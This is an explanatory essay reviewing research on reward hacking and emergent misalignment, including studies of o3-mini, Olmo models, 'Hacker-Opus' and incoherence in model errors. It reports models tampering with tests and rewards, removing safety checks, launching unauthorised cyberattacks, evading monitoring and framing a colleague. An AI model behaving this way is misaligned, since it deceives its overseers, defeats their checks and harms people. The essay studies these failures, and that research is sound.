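Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to tamper with tests in about 80% of its coding tasks because its grader didn't catch it. The model gave no misaligned answers to their 44 prompts. But it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to answer confidently when it lacked the tools a question required, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. So the misconduct had spread, but mostly to other situations where the model had a task to complete.

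Anthropic researchers later found broader effects in models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to repeat this at the UK AI Security Institute using four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, they described possible cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented blog posts, research papers and other documents that described the cheats.

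All four models learned to cheat with most settings in the first version, but only the two Olmo models did so in the second. The effects on other behaviour were very uneven. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% of the time. A model that had taken on a thoroughly evil character should have done badly on both.

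Text may also account for some of the misconduct. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's study found no such effect. The early increase makes it harder to tell how much the cheating itself contributed.

If misconduct spreads because cheating implies a bad character, developers might prevent the spread by teaching the model that cheating is compatible with good character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking this way. The model then practised on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. This result fits somewhat poorly with the persona account, which holds that documents about the Assistant should change how a model understands its own behaviour. Perhaps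 the documents gave the model a fact it could repeat but did little to change how training on cheating affected it.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* gives the clearest support for the reward candidate. Researchers trained "Hacker-Opus", a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it remained well behaved in tests without a clear grader. Hacker-Opus is much closer to the passer than to a villain, because its misconduct depended on whether there was a score to gain.

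The result also fits an if-else compromise, in which Hacker-Opus kept the Assistant's character for ordinary conversation and pursued reward when it detected a grader. Alternatively, it may always have wanted reward, and behaved well elsewhere because good behaviour had usually earned reward in training. Tests without a grader can't easily separate these explanations, because both predict the same behaviour there. A more informative test would offer the model a choice between a high score and something the Assistant strongly cares about, and vary the stakes on each side.

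Hacker-Opus shows what reinforcement learning can produce, not what it usually produces, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws. But the same pattern may be appearing in less artificial settings. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had misbehaved during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release checks missed severe misalignment in its own models. It has been removing or repairing environments that reward misconduct.

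### Larger models and longer tasks

More capable models can find more ways to cheat, but these experiments don't show that cheating makes larger models broadly misaligned more readily. When Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the prompt, the larger Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 6.4%, compared with 4.0–4.3% for the smaller one. When the models learned about the cheats from documents instead, the smaller model scored higher, at 10.0–12.8% compared with 5.7–6.3%. With only two sizes and a few runs of each, these figures don't establish a trend. Wang and colleagues describe other work in which 40% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers showed emergent misalignment, so the effect doesn't require a frontier model.

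Size could also affect how consistently a model pursues whatever it aims at. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance measures how much its responses differ when it repeats a task. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while one that failed differently each time would have high variance. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error.

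They apply this to coding by checking which tests a model's program passes. Suppose one model always passes the same eight tests out of ten and always fails the other two. Its error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another model passes each test 80% of the time, but fails different ones on different attempts. Its error is also 0.2, but bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.8.

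Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. This could be because those questions are harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time, which makes it hard to attribute a settled wish for survival to it.

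Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of language models, more capable systems may be dangerous more often because they cause unpredictable accidents than because they steadily pursue a bad goal.

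However, this measure of incoherence can rise because a model has improved. For a single test that a model passes with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence is p. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 80% becomes four times as "incoherent", even though its variance is 0.16 in both cases and its error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. This is a reason not to read too much into a rising ratio when the larger model is also much better at the task. It doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar.

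Inconsistent errors don't favour any one candidate on Kokotajlo's list. They fit better with his suggestion that an agent's goals may be stable only in a normal range of situations and hard to predict outside it. People are often like this too. Two friends who seem to share values may disagree completely about a strange thought experiment, and both may act differently from how they said they would if the situation arises.

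Longer tasks also give errors more time to accumulate. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent can't do this with an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database. Other kinds of error correction might help, and most of the models became slightly less incoherent when told to reason for longer.

The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* all had clear targets, apart from some of the safety questions, and Hägele and colleagues don't believe that flawed rewards meaningfully affected the results. They say that bias can arise because a model fails to pursue the training objective, or because that objective differs from what the developers wanted. They worry that the second source will dominate as models become more capable, because a capable model will make few other mistakes. Hacker-Opus is an example of what that could look like. Its cheating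 scored well but wasn't what its developers wanted, so greater reliability would only have made it cheat more consistently.
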